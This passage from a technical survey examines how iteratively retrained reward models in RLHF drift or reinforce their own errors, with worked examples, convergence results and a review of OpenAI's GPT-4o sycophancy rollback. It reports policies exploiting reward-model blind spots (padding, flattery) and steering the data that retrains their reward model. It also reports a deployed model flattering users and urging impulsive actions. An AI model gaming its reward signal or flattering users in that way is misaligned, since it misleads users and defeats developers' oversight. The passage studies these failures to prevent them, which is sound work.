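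Separate models can have very similar faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence. Switching the labeller from one such model to another may therefore leave the same mistakes in place. Consensus methods have this problem too, since, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, even refined forms of voting depend on the model's own distribution of answers.

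Wrong labels do much less harm if their errors are unrelated. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority voting can replace checking answers, and whether the voting errors share a component across a batch of questions. The average of 100 errors of similar size is only about a tenth as large as one of them if they push the policy in unrelated directions, but averaging doesn't reduce them at all if they all push it in the same direction.

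A separate model can provide useful labels if it has knowledge that the reward model lacks. Its agreement is useful only to the extent that it could have disagreed for a good reason. For example, a stronger judge may recognise a false statement that the reward model misses. A program that runs code can also expose errors, without depending on either model's preferences.

Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with one that makes labels from agreement among a policy's own responses. The other method generates ten responses to each prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. On summaries, where a common response isn't necessarily a good one, the policy's average win rate with the 1-billion-parameter model was 57.1%, lower than the 62.9% with a frozen reward model. The results varied widely between seeds.

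### Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable

Instead of updating the reward model, a developer can discourage the policy from going where the scores are uncertain. Huang and colleagues describe several earlier methods of this kind, including the work on ensembles by Coste and colleagues. In a pessimistic ensemble, several reward models score each response, and the policy trains on a cautious combination such as

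$$R(x,y) = \operatorname{mean}_i\, r_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\operatorname{std}_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

or simply on the lowest score. RUNE, described earlier, adds the disagreement as a bonus to encourage exploration, while a pessimistic ensemble subtracts it.

As with optimism, the benefit is clear if we know a margin w(x) that the error in the estimated reward r̂(x) never exceeds. Let x̂ be the behaviour with the highest r̂ − w, and x* the best behaviour. Then

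$$r(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \hat{r}(\hat{x}) - w(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \hat{r}(x^*) - w(x^*) \;\ge\; r(x^*) - 2w(x^*)$$

The policy's shortfall is at most twice the margin on the best behaviour. Large errors on other behaviours don't raise this limit, as long as the margins there are also large enough to cover them.

Real ensembles provide only the disagreement between their members. In the earlier example, all three reward models scored the padded summary at 2.7 or more and the summary with two facts at 2. Using the lowest score would still favour padding, and subtracting λ times the standard deviation would prevent this only if λ were above about 4. Eisenstein and co-authors state this limitation in the title of their 2024 paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

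Pessimism also makes the policy avoid good behaviour that is unfamiliar. If the concise summary from the earlier example has an estimated reward of 1.5 and a margin of 2, its pessimistic score is −0.5. The familiar summary scores 2, so the policy would avoid the concise one. Without new labels, the margin never shrinks, and the policy keeps avoiding the concise summary even though it is better.

A stronger KL penalty has a similar drawback, because it limits real improvement as well as undeserved gains in reward. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.03 increased the gold score, so the higher setting was already preventing useful improvement.

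The table compares these options with collecting new human labels.

| Approach | New evidence about people's preferences | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels | Judgements of the policy's current behaviour | Slow and costly, and the judges may share a bias |
| Reweighted old labels | None | Can't fill gaps in the old data |
| Policy's hidden states | None directly, though the policy may already have learned some preferences | The reward model's own ranking supplies the labels |
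| Newer policy labelled as better | Indirect, and only while the policy is really improving | Rewards exploitation once the policy starts to get worse |
| Model judging its own answers | None beyond what the model already knows | The judge and the policy share mistakes |
| Pessimistic ensemble | None | Misses shared errors and avoids unfamiliar good behaviour |
| Stronger KL penalty | None | Holds back real improvements along with exploited errors |

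## Can retraining strengthen the reward model's errors?

Retraining can make a reward model's errors worse even when every new label is correct. Suppose an agent chooses a number x between −2 and 2, and the true reward is 1 − x², which is highest at 0. The reward model can represent only straight lines. In each round, judges accurately score behaviour very close to the agent's current x, the reward model fits a line to those scores, and the agent moves to the line's highest point.

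The agent starts at x = 1, where the true reward is 0 and its slope is −2. The line falls to the right, so the agent moves to the left end, −2. The slope there is +4, so the next line rises to the right and the agent moves to 2. The slope there is −4, so the agent moves back to −2. It keeps alternating between the two ends, where the true reward is −3, lower than the 0 it started with.

Each line is accurate at the point where the judges looked, but elsewhere it overestimates the reward by the square of the distance from that point. The first line predicts a reward of 6 at −2, where the true reward is −3, so it is 9 points too high. Every later line is 16 points too high at the opposite end. Retraining removes each overestimate after the agent has exploited it, but creates one at least as large at the other end.

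### Older labels, better models and shorter steps

The problem remains if the developer keeps old labels. Suppose the developer keeps one label from each round and weights them all equally. The labels at 1 and −2 give a line that rises to the right, so the agent goes to 2, as before. The agent now stays there for a few rounds, until there are enough labels at 2 to make the line slope down to the right, and then it jumps back to −2. The jumps are less frequent, but the true reward is still −3 in every round. Labels spread evenly over the whole range wouldn't help either, because the best line through them is flat and gives the agent no direction to move in.

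A more flexible reward model fixes this problem. A quadratic curve fits the labels at 1, −2 and 2 exactly, so the agent moves to 0 in the next round and stays there.

Shorter steps also work, even with a straight line. If the agent can move at most 0.5 per round, it goes from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, where the line is flat. Each line overrates the point the agent moves to by at most 0.25. Whether the agent lands exactly on 0 depends on where it starts. An agent that started at 0.8 would end up alternating between 0.3 and −0.2, but the true reward at both points is above 0.9.

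### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of loop in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In RLHF, the reward model's scores influence the behaviour that judges label next.

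Retraining converges to a single stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged, if

$$s < \frac{m}{L}$$

The data's sensitivity, s, is the furthest the data can shift, on average, when the model's parameters change by 1. The loss must curve upwards by at least m everywhere, and its slope can change by at most L when a data point or the parameters move by 1. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sL/m.

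A penalty for leaving the starting point can make the example satisfy this condition. Suppose the agent maximises the line's value minus (β/2)(x − 1)². If the line's slope is θ, the agent moves to 1 + θ/β, so s = 1/β. If the reward model's loss is half the squared error in its slope, then m = 1 and L = 2, and the condition becomes β > 2. At β = 4 the agent goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.625, approaching 2/3. At β = 1 it still ends up alternating between −2 and 2.

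The penalty stops the cycle but also keeps the agent from reaching the optimum. The true reward at 2/3 is only about 0.56, and no penalty that meets the condition raises it above 0.75. With a limit on each step instead, the agent can still reach the optimum, because the limit applies to the distance from its current position.

Without these assumptions, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. The retrained model predicts 1, then 0, then 1 again, and is always wrong. They also prove that if the loss has no minimum curvature, retraining can cycle however weakly the model affects the data.

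That second result matters for reward models. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to a difference in scores is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response wins. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%, so a confident reward model has little curvature to keep its scores from shifting. A neural network's loss may not have the required curvature at all. In a simulation described below, researchers measured the curvature of a small reward network's loss at 81 points during training, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point.

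### A stable reward model can be a bad one

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a coin toss, and the coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose a feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (0.2 + 0.25θ)X. Retraining settles at θ ≈ 0.27, where the predicted probability equals the true one and the mean squared error is about 0.179. At θ = 0.4 the prediction is too extreme, but the error is lower, at 0.170, because the coin is more biased and so easier to predict.

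Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best ones if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss curves strongly enough. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that this guarantee can be uninformative. In one version of their example, a model with parameter θ produces the data point z = 0.75θ and has the loss θ²/2 − θz. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to zero. But the loss of each model on the data it produces is −θ²/4, which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst model. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas go unchallenged there but may not hold up outside.

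These results are about prediction error, but the goal of RLHF is a policy with high true reward. The policy at the stable point can have low true reward even when the reward model makes no error there. For example, a policy that gives the same poor response to every prompt would be very easy to score accurately.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, proves that retraining can strengthen the errors of a simple reward model. In the one-dimensional case, the agent chooses a number y, and the reward model scores it as w × y. The agent maximises this score minus (β/2)y², which acts as a KL penalty, so it chooses y = w/β. Judges report the true utility U(y), and retraining adjusts w to match their reports.

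Suppose β = 0.2 and the utility is U(y) = 10e^(−0.3(y − 3.46)²), which peaks at 10 when y = 3.46. These are the settings of the paper's simulation with a linear reward model, if we consider only the direction of the peak. When the agent reaches the peak, the label of 10 gives w = 10/3.46, or about 2.9. The agent continues past the peak because the predicted score rises by 2.9 for each further unit of y, while the penalty rises by only 0.7. It stops at about y = 5, where w is 1 and the true utility has fallen to about 5. The reward model correctly predicts 5 there, so further labels change nothing.

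In more dimensions, the reward model can also keep an early mistake about direction. Each update adds a multiple of y to w, and y is a multiple of w, so w never changes direction. In the paper's simulation, the ideal value is zero in 47 of the 50 dimensions, and any other value there lowers the utility. The simulation starts w with small random errors in those 47 dimensions. If the agent always made its best choice, these errors would stay in the same proportion to the rest of w, and the true utility would settle at about 3.9.

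### The agent's influence on the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader. Its parameters θ determine the data, and the reward model follows by choosing the parameters φ*(θ) that fit those data best. If J is the policy's usual objective, its average score minus the KL penalty, then what the policy will obtain after retraining is J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, its gradient has two terms:

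$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter steering}}$$

Standard algorithms such as PPO follow only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term accounts for how the policy's behaviour affects its own future scores by changing the data used to retrain the reward model.

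In the one-dimensional example, the usual term is w − βy. Retraining sets w to U(y)/y, so the steering term is y × dw/dy, which equals U′(y) − U(y)/y. The two terms add up to U′(y) − βy, the gradient of the true utility minus the cost. At the peak, the usual term is about +2.2 and the steering term about −2.9, so an agent that follows both reduces y. It settles at y ≈ 3.35 with a true utility of 9.96, although its reward model is the same straight line.

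Foresight helps here because the retrained reward model correctly scores whatever the agent is doing. More generally, if a reward model with an adjustable constant is fitted to numerical labels by least squares, its average prediction on the training data equals the average label. If those data come from the current policy, a policy that anticipates retraining can raise its expected score only by raising its true reward. Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The argument also requires correct labels, since an agent that can cause incorrect labels might gain by steering the reward model towards errors.

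These loops can also fail without steering. In the example that opened this section, the line always matches the true reward and its slope at the agent's position, so the steering term is zero. The agent moves in the right direction but much too far, and adding the steering term would not stop the cycle.

Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" for what happens when a policy ignores steering. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and by their account, retraining on the resulting data reinforces those errors. Their informal explanation in an appendix makes a weaker claim, that the reward model may well correct an overestimate, but by then the policy has moved to another region that the reward model scores inaccurately. In the linear example, the error in direction persists without growing. Reinforcement is therefore only one of several ways the loop can fail.

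### Adding the missing term

The proposed remedy is foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds an estimate of the steering term to each response's score. The exact correction is how much the policy's average score would change after retraining if a response became slightly more common. Calculating it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for a large network.

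A simpler version considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. If r is the score, U the true utility and g the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the score in proportion to

$$-(r - U)\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

Suppose a response scores 5 but is worth 3, and the squared length of g is 4. The correction is (3 − 5) × 4 = −8, which at a strength of 0.1 lowers the score to 4.2. A response that the reward model underrates gets a bonus. The correction grows with the length of g because a response with a larger gradient has more effect on the reward model's parameters.

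This "relaxed" version needs the true utility U, which developers don't have. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If that update lowered a response's score, the method treats the score as still too high. The estimate needs no extra labels, but it relies on the latest change predicting the remaining error well.

### A simulation with a short memory

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the relaxed version on a problem where they knew the true utility. The agent chose a vector of ten numbers, and the utility was a smooth peak of height 10. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 training steps, and the program then added five newly labelled samples to the reward model's data. The standard policy moved towards the peak at first but then drifted away, while the policy with the correction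 converged to the peak. This result held across five random seeds.

However, the reward model trained on only the latest 50 of the run's 20,000 samples, or ten iterations' worth. The random variation in the agent's choices also shrank from 0.1 to 0.001, so late in training those samples all came from a tiny region around the current policy.

The paper's ablations, which use the standard method without the correction, suggest that these choices caused much of the problem. With the same 50 samples, a larger network (two layers of 256 units) largely eliminated the collapse. With the small network, increasing the memory from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every sample let the policy approach the optimum.

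Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model is too small to represent the true utility. But the small network did well when it kept all its data, so it must have had enough capacity. Forgetting seems a better explanation. The network continued training from its previous weights, and each update on a narrow set of recent samples could disturb what it had learned about other regions. A larger network may be able to fit the new samples with less disturbance, although the ablations don't test this.

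The simulation also supports the simplified correction, which pointed in nearly the same direction as one calculated with the full matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This held even though the theory assumes a loss that curves upwards everywhere. The curvature measurements described earlier come from this simulation and show that the assumption was false throughout.

### The test with a language model

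For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, as the policy and trained it on 500 prompts. The policy wrote eight short responses to each prompt. The standard method selected the response with the highest reward-model score, while FPO added its correction before selecting. The policy then trained on the selected response, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that response and a reference response.

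After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |
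| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 63.1% |

The relaxed version clearly did better, but it had more information. It used the true preferences to correct the scores of all eight responses, while the standard method used them only to label the comparison with the selected response. A developer who knew the true preferences for all eight responses could select the one people like best. A fair test of foresight would give the standard method the same extra labels.

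The lookahead version is the one developers could use, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was trained only once, so neither p-value accounts for variation between training runs. The lookahead policy also did slightly worse against the relaxed policy than the standard policy did, which we wouldn't expect if it were really better than the standard one. However, the lookahead method's estimate of the reward model's error had the correct sign for about 93% of the responses.

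The "true preferences" in this test came from an unusual source, a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which preferred whichever response it found more probable. Since the policy started from that model too, a correction based on these preferences favours text that the starting policy would probably have written. Part of the relaxed version's advantage may therefore come from staying closer to the starting policy, which a KL penalty would also achieve. The published comparisons leave out the starting model, so they can't show whether standard training made the policy less truthful at all.

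Gauthier and colleagues also limited the reward model by freezing all of it except the final layer, which calculates a weighted sum of fixed features. This makes it close to the linear reward model in their proof, and this kind of restriction makes collapse more likely. Developers normally train the whole network, and this experiment gives little evidence about how often collapse would happen when they do.

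### When correct labels are enough

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a reason to expect that correct labels will usually correct the model. Suppose judges report the true reward R(x), and the current policy determines only how often each behaviour x appears, with weight q(x). The reward model f then minimises

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\big(f(x) - R(x)\big)^2$$

If f can take any value at each x, the loss is lowest when f(x) = R(x) wherever q(x) is above zero. Changing the weights changes how much each error counts but not which f is best. A loop with correct labels can therefore go wrong only if the reward model is too inflexible, the data miss some behaviour, or training fails to find the best fit.

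The earlier failures fit this account. The straight line was too inflexible, and replacing it with a quadratic fixed the problem. The early labels included no padded summaries, and adding one label on padding corrected the weights. In the ten-dimensional simulation, the full history covered regions that the latest 50 samples left out. The experiments of Wolf and colleagues also fit it, since keeping every label worked best and the gap between the reward model and the gold model narrowed over four rounds.

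The policy may not provide the coverage the argument needs, because it tends to abandon behaviour that the reward model underrates. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) examines agents that always take the option they currently rate highest. It finds that they succeed only in problems where trying a bad option is enough to reveal that it is bad, and any reasonable algorithm would succeed in those too.

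Hardt also considers labels that depend partly on the model's own predictions. Each label is a times the item's real quality plus b times the model's current prediction, so each round multiplies the part of the prediction not due to quality by b. If clicks on a website depend 90% on an item's position in the model's ranking and 10% on its quality, b is 0.9 and an initial error halves in about seven rounds. If b is 1.5, the error grows by half each round. A penalty on large predictions can make the error shrink instead, and the model then ends up ranking items by quality, although the size of its predictions is wrong.

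When some new labels are copied from the current model's judgments, keeping all the old labels slows the correction of errors. Suppose the initial labels contain an error, and each round adds as many labels as there were at the start, half of them correct and half copied from the current model. After four rounds, a model trained only on the newest labels has about 6% of the original error left, while a model trained on the whole collection still has 49%. Developers have good reason to keep all the labels they trust, but they should remove labels they know to be wrong.

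Even flexible models, full coverage and honest judges may not be enough if no single reward fits people's preferences. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse a method that trains the policy directly on preferences, using each response's win rate against the current policy instead of a learned reward. They prove that repeated training can oscillate if preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy.

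The formula makes each response's new probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(win rate/β). Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time, and the reference policy gives all three equal probability. If the current policy produces only A, C has the highest win rate against it. At β = 0.1, the next policy produces C 98% of the time, the second produces mostly B, and the third produces mostly A again. At β = 1, the probabilities settle at a third each.

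Chen and colleagues also show that consistent preferences can make the policy collapse onto a single response. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A's win rate is always 0.1 higher than B's. With β = 0.1 and a fixed reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the policy writes A 73% of the time, no matter how many rounds it trains. If each new policy becomes the next reference, A's odds are multiplied by e every round, and after five rounds the policy writes A more than 99% of the time.

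## What makes the learned reward drift from round to round?

Reward drift is a change in the learned reward that doesn't reflect better knowledge of the true reward. Correcting the padded summary's score with one new label was therefore not drift. Drift can happen because comparisons don't determine the zero point or scale of the scores, the reward model loses accuracy on old behaviour, the judges or their standards change, or the developer adds a new kind of feedback. Unlike the self-reinforcing loops of the last section, it can occur even if the policy stays the same.

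### The same ranking with different scores

Adding a constant to every score changes no predicted preference, so each retrained reward model can end up with a different zero point. The scale depends on how consistently the judges choose, because a difference of 1 always predicts a 73% preference. If the judges pick the better of two summaries 70% of the time, the fitted difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If a more careful team picks it 90% of the time, the difference for the same two summaries is 2.2.

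When every label on a pair of responses favours the same one, the data put no upper limit on the difference between their scores, and only regularisation (a penalty on large weights or scores) stops that difference from growing. Suppose the penalty adds 10d² to the total loss, where d is the good response's score minus the bad one's. With 1,000 comparisons that all favour the good response, the loss is lowest at d ≈ 2.8. With 10,000, it is lowest at d ≈ 4.7, even though the labels rank the two responses the same way in both cases.

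The Atari systems had several settings of this kind. Christiano and colleagues continually adjusted their weight penalty to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Like Ibarz and colleagues, they also assumed that 10% of answers were random. Under that assumption, a judge who errs on 10% of pairs produces a reward difference of 2.8, while one who errs on 5% produces no finite difference, because random answering already accounts for every mistake. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates between 5% and 10% in their human labellers, so a modest change in how carefully people label could change the reward's scale a lot.

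The table shows two reward models that rank three summaries in the same order. The second model's scores are twice the first's, plus 3. The last two columns give the optimal policy for each model under a KL penalty of strength β = 1, assuming the reference policy writes all three summaries equally often.

| Summary | First model's score | Second model's score | Policy trained on the first | Policy trained on the second |
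|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| B | 1 | 5 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| C | 2 | 7 | 66.5% | 86.7% |

The extra 3 points don't affect the policy, because every response gets them. Doubling the scale has the same effect as halving β, and the KL divergence from the reference policy rises from 0.27 to 0.66 nats. A developer who plots the average score of these three summaries would see it rise from 1 to 5, although the summaries haven't changed.

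A change in the reward model's zero point matters to an agent that stores estimates of future reward. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the new reward model scores every step 0.1 lower than the old one. Every value should fall by 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. If the agent's stored estimates are 20 for action A and 19 for action B, the correct ones are now 10 and 9, and A is still better. But the agent mostly takes A, so A's estimate falls first, and once it drops below 19 the agent switches to B. Its choices stay unreliable until both estimates have come down. Relabelling the stored experience corrects the rewards, but the value network still has to learn from them.

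A constant added to the reward also matters if the agent can end an episode early. With an extra 0.1 per step, an agent earns 10 more points by surviving 100 steps longer, while a constant of −0.1 gives it a reason to die quickly. Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, hid the ends of episodes from their Atari agents. Christiano and colleagues did this to keep the endings from revealing the task, but it also made a constant harmless in the long run.

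### What normalisation fixes

Ibarz and colleagues reset the zero point and scale every 100,000 steps. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's raw scores r over all the labelled clips, the agent trained on

$$r' = 0.05 \times \frac{r - m}{s}$$

The normalised rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value the researchers found by experiment. They describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the reward. They also tried a learning algorithm that should have been less sensitive, but couldn't get it to train stably. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.05 for Atari and 1 for the simulated robots. They normalised each reward model in their ensemble before averaging, which keeps a model with a large scale from dominating the average.

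Wolf and colleagues prove that normalisation makes two reward models identical if they differ only in zero point and (positive) scale. For both models in the table, the normalised scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 standard deviations. But the proof covers models compared on the same behaviour, and in a retraining loop the labelled set keeps growing. Suppose half the labelled moments have a raw score of 0 and half a score of 1, which become −0.05 and +0.05 when scaled to a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent then improves, and new labels double the set by adding moments that score 3. The raw mean is now 1.75 and the standard deviation 1.3, so normalisation alone moves the reward for a raw score of 1 from +0.05 to −0.03. A developer can avoid this drift by computing m and s on a fixed set of behaviour, much as Stiennon and colleagues used their reference summaries to set the zero point.

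Normalisation can't correct the spacing between scores. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing rewards of 10 and 100. One reward model might score three events at 0, 1 and 2, and its successor at 0, 1 and 10. Both rank the events alike, but an agent choosing between three of the middle event and one of the best should take the three under the first model and the one under the second. In the game Seaquest, the labels didn't adequately reflect how much more the agent earns by collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies.

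Even the ranking can depend on which pairs the judges compare. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which some pairs are harder to judge than others. With one choice of numbers, judges prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5% and B to C 62.2%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores A at about 0.27, B at 0.33 and C at 0, so it ranks B above A although the judges prefer A to B. The same model would score A highest if the judges compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A new rule for choosing pairs could therefore reverse the order of A and B even if the judges' preferences stayed the same.

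### Forgetting earlier behaviour

A reward model trained mainly on recent behaviour can lose accuracy on behaviour that the agent has left behind. This matters if the agent returns to that behaviour, as it does when a developer restarts the policy each round. In the straight-line example, the line that best fits summaries of six to eight sentences slopes downwards. A restarted policy that writes one sentence would learn from that line to write nothing, and its true reward would fall from 5 to 0.

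Christiano and colleagues ran this risk for most of their Atari training because they kept only the latest 3,000 labels for the reward model. Their labelling schedule implies that the last clips from the untrained agent dropped out of this set after about 16 million of the 50 million steps.

Direct measurements of forgetting are scarce. In the clearest one, Pathmanathan and Huang continued training a reward model on corrected failures alone and found that its accuracy on ordinary pairs was near chance. Meta's chat-character reward models avoided such a loss, but they were trained on every batch so far. Wolf and colleagues tested a version trained on only the newest labels, but their results don't show whether forgetting occurs, because they measured the policy's gold score and not the reward model's accuracy on first-round comparisons. They also trained each reward model from the same base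 checkpoint, so this version had never seen the old labels and could not have forgotten them.

Research on language models gives indirect evidence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found, across several tasks and model families, that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, mainly because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current outputs. Reward models are also trained by supervised learning, which suggests that they are vulnerable to forgetting too. But they don't generate the responses they learn from, so the remedy of training on a model's own outputs doesn't carry over directly. *COPR* (2024) notes that a language model trained directly on new preferences may forget older ones, and proposes penalizing the current policy for moving away from the best policy for the earlier preferences.

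### Who judges, and by what standard?

A change in the mix of judges can reverse a learned preference even if no judge changes their mind. Suppose one group of judges prefers detailed answers 80% of the time and another prefers them 30% of the time. If the first group supplies 70% of the labels, detailed answers win 65% of comparisons and score about 0.62 higher. If the first group's share falls to 30%, detailed answers win 45% and score about 0.20 lower.

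In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, judges applied their own standards. The person labelling Montezuma's Revenge penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, judges favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could gain reward by missing the ball on purpose, because the ball was easy to hit after the restart.

A single person's standard can also change while they are grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift". As its participants graded a language model's outputs, some added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and some reinterpreted old criteria to fit what the model was producing. Although grading requires criteria, participants needed to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were. One participant also gave a grade only to stay consistent with earlier ones,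 which makes labels look stable even though the judge's opinion has changed.

A change in people's standards can be either learning or drift. The new labels are better evidence of the true reward if people understand their own wishes better after seeing more outputs, but they may be worse if the latest outputs have merely drawn attention to one feature. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about its own results, because its participants added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs, and some of their earlier themes became less common. People's preferences can also actually change, which makes the old labels out of date even if they were correct when the judges gave them.

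Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how stable expert judgement is. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas out of 10 in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, each person rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that was the same both times. The two ratings of the unchanged idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On average, the second rating was 0.44 points higher.

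Between the waves, the researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas. The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first. But when the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the unchanged idea, they found a loss of 0.16 points.

This is better evidence that judges are inconsistent than that their standards moved together. The average rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the corrected result, −0.77 to 0.45, is wide enough to include the whole original gain. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in the weight that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. That is reassuring for reward models trained on comparisons. A judge who becomes half a point more generous to everything still prefers the same response, so greater leniency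 would not affect the labels. Inconsistency would affect them and shrink the scale of the scores.

### A new signal outweighs the old ones

Developers often train a policy on several rewards at once, and adding another can make the combined reward drift. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

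The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The reward shifted even though OpenAI's written guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy throughout.

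OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and does not report the weights of the signals or a test with each change removed. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, adds an intuition that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move. A difference in scale can have the same result. Suppose the primary reward model scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and a feedback model scores it 0.5 points above. The frank answer's total is then 0.5 higher. If the next feedback model's scores are three times as large, the flattering answer's total is 0.5 higher, although each model's ranking is unchanged.

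OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good but weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophantic behaviour, and no evaluation required for release tracked it. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a bias with the new reward and was likely to favour the behaviour that reward had encouraged. In its first post on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

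Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

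### How to tell drift from improvement

A developer can keep human-labelled comparisons from every round out of training as a fixed test set, then report each reward model's accuracy on each round's comparisons. If accuracy on early rounds falls after retraining, that suggests forgetting. With 1,000 comparisons per round and accuracy near 70%, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so small changes may be noise.

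Accuracy doesn't reveal a change in zero point or scale, since both models in the table above would have the same accuracy. It also can't show errors on behaviour missing from the set, which is how OpenAI's evaluations failed. And if people's standards have changed, a reward model that follows the new standard will look worse on the old labels.

Relabelling old pairs can detect such a change. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round, and judges should not know which ones they are. Some labels will flip by chance. Judges who pick the better response 90% of the time will agree with their earlier choice on only 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). But chance flips should go equally often in both directions. Suppose 180 of 1,000 labels flip on pairs of one long and one short answer. A split of 95 to 85 could easily be chance, but if 120 flips favour the longer answer and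 60 the shorter, the standard has almost certainly changed.

Having both the original judges and new ones relabel the pairs helps to show whether labels changed because the staff changed or because the original judges changed their minds. The results can still be misleading if judges remember their earlier answers. The check also misses standards that apply only to new kinds of behaviour, and it can't show whether the new standard is better.

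A developer can compare two successive reward models by how they rank the same fixed set of responses. Rankings ignore harmless differences in zero point, but they also hide changes in scale and spacing that affect the policy. Plotting one model's scores against the other's shows these changes. If the points lie on a rising straight line, only the zero point and scale have changed, and normalisation can remove the difference. Ibarz and colleagues used such plots to compare learned rewards with game scores. In Qbert, the reward learned from human labels missed fine distinctions over 25 steps but closely matched the game score over 1,000 steps, so the result depends on the length of behaviour being compared.

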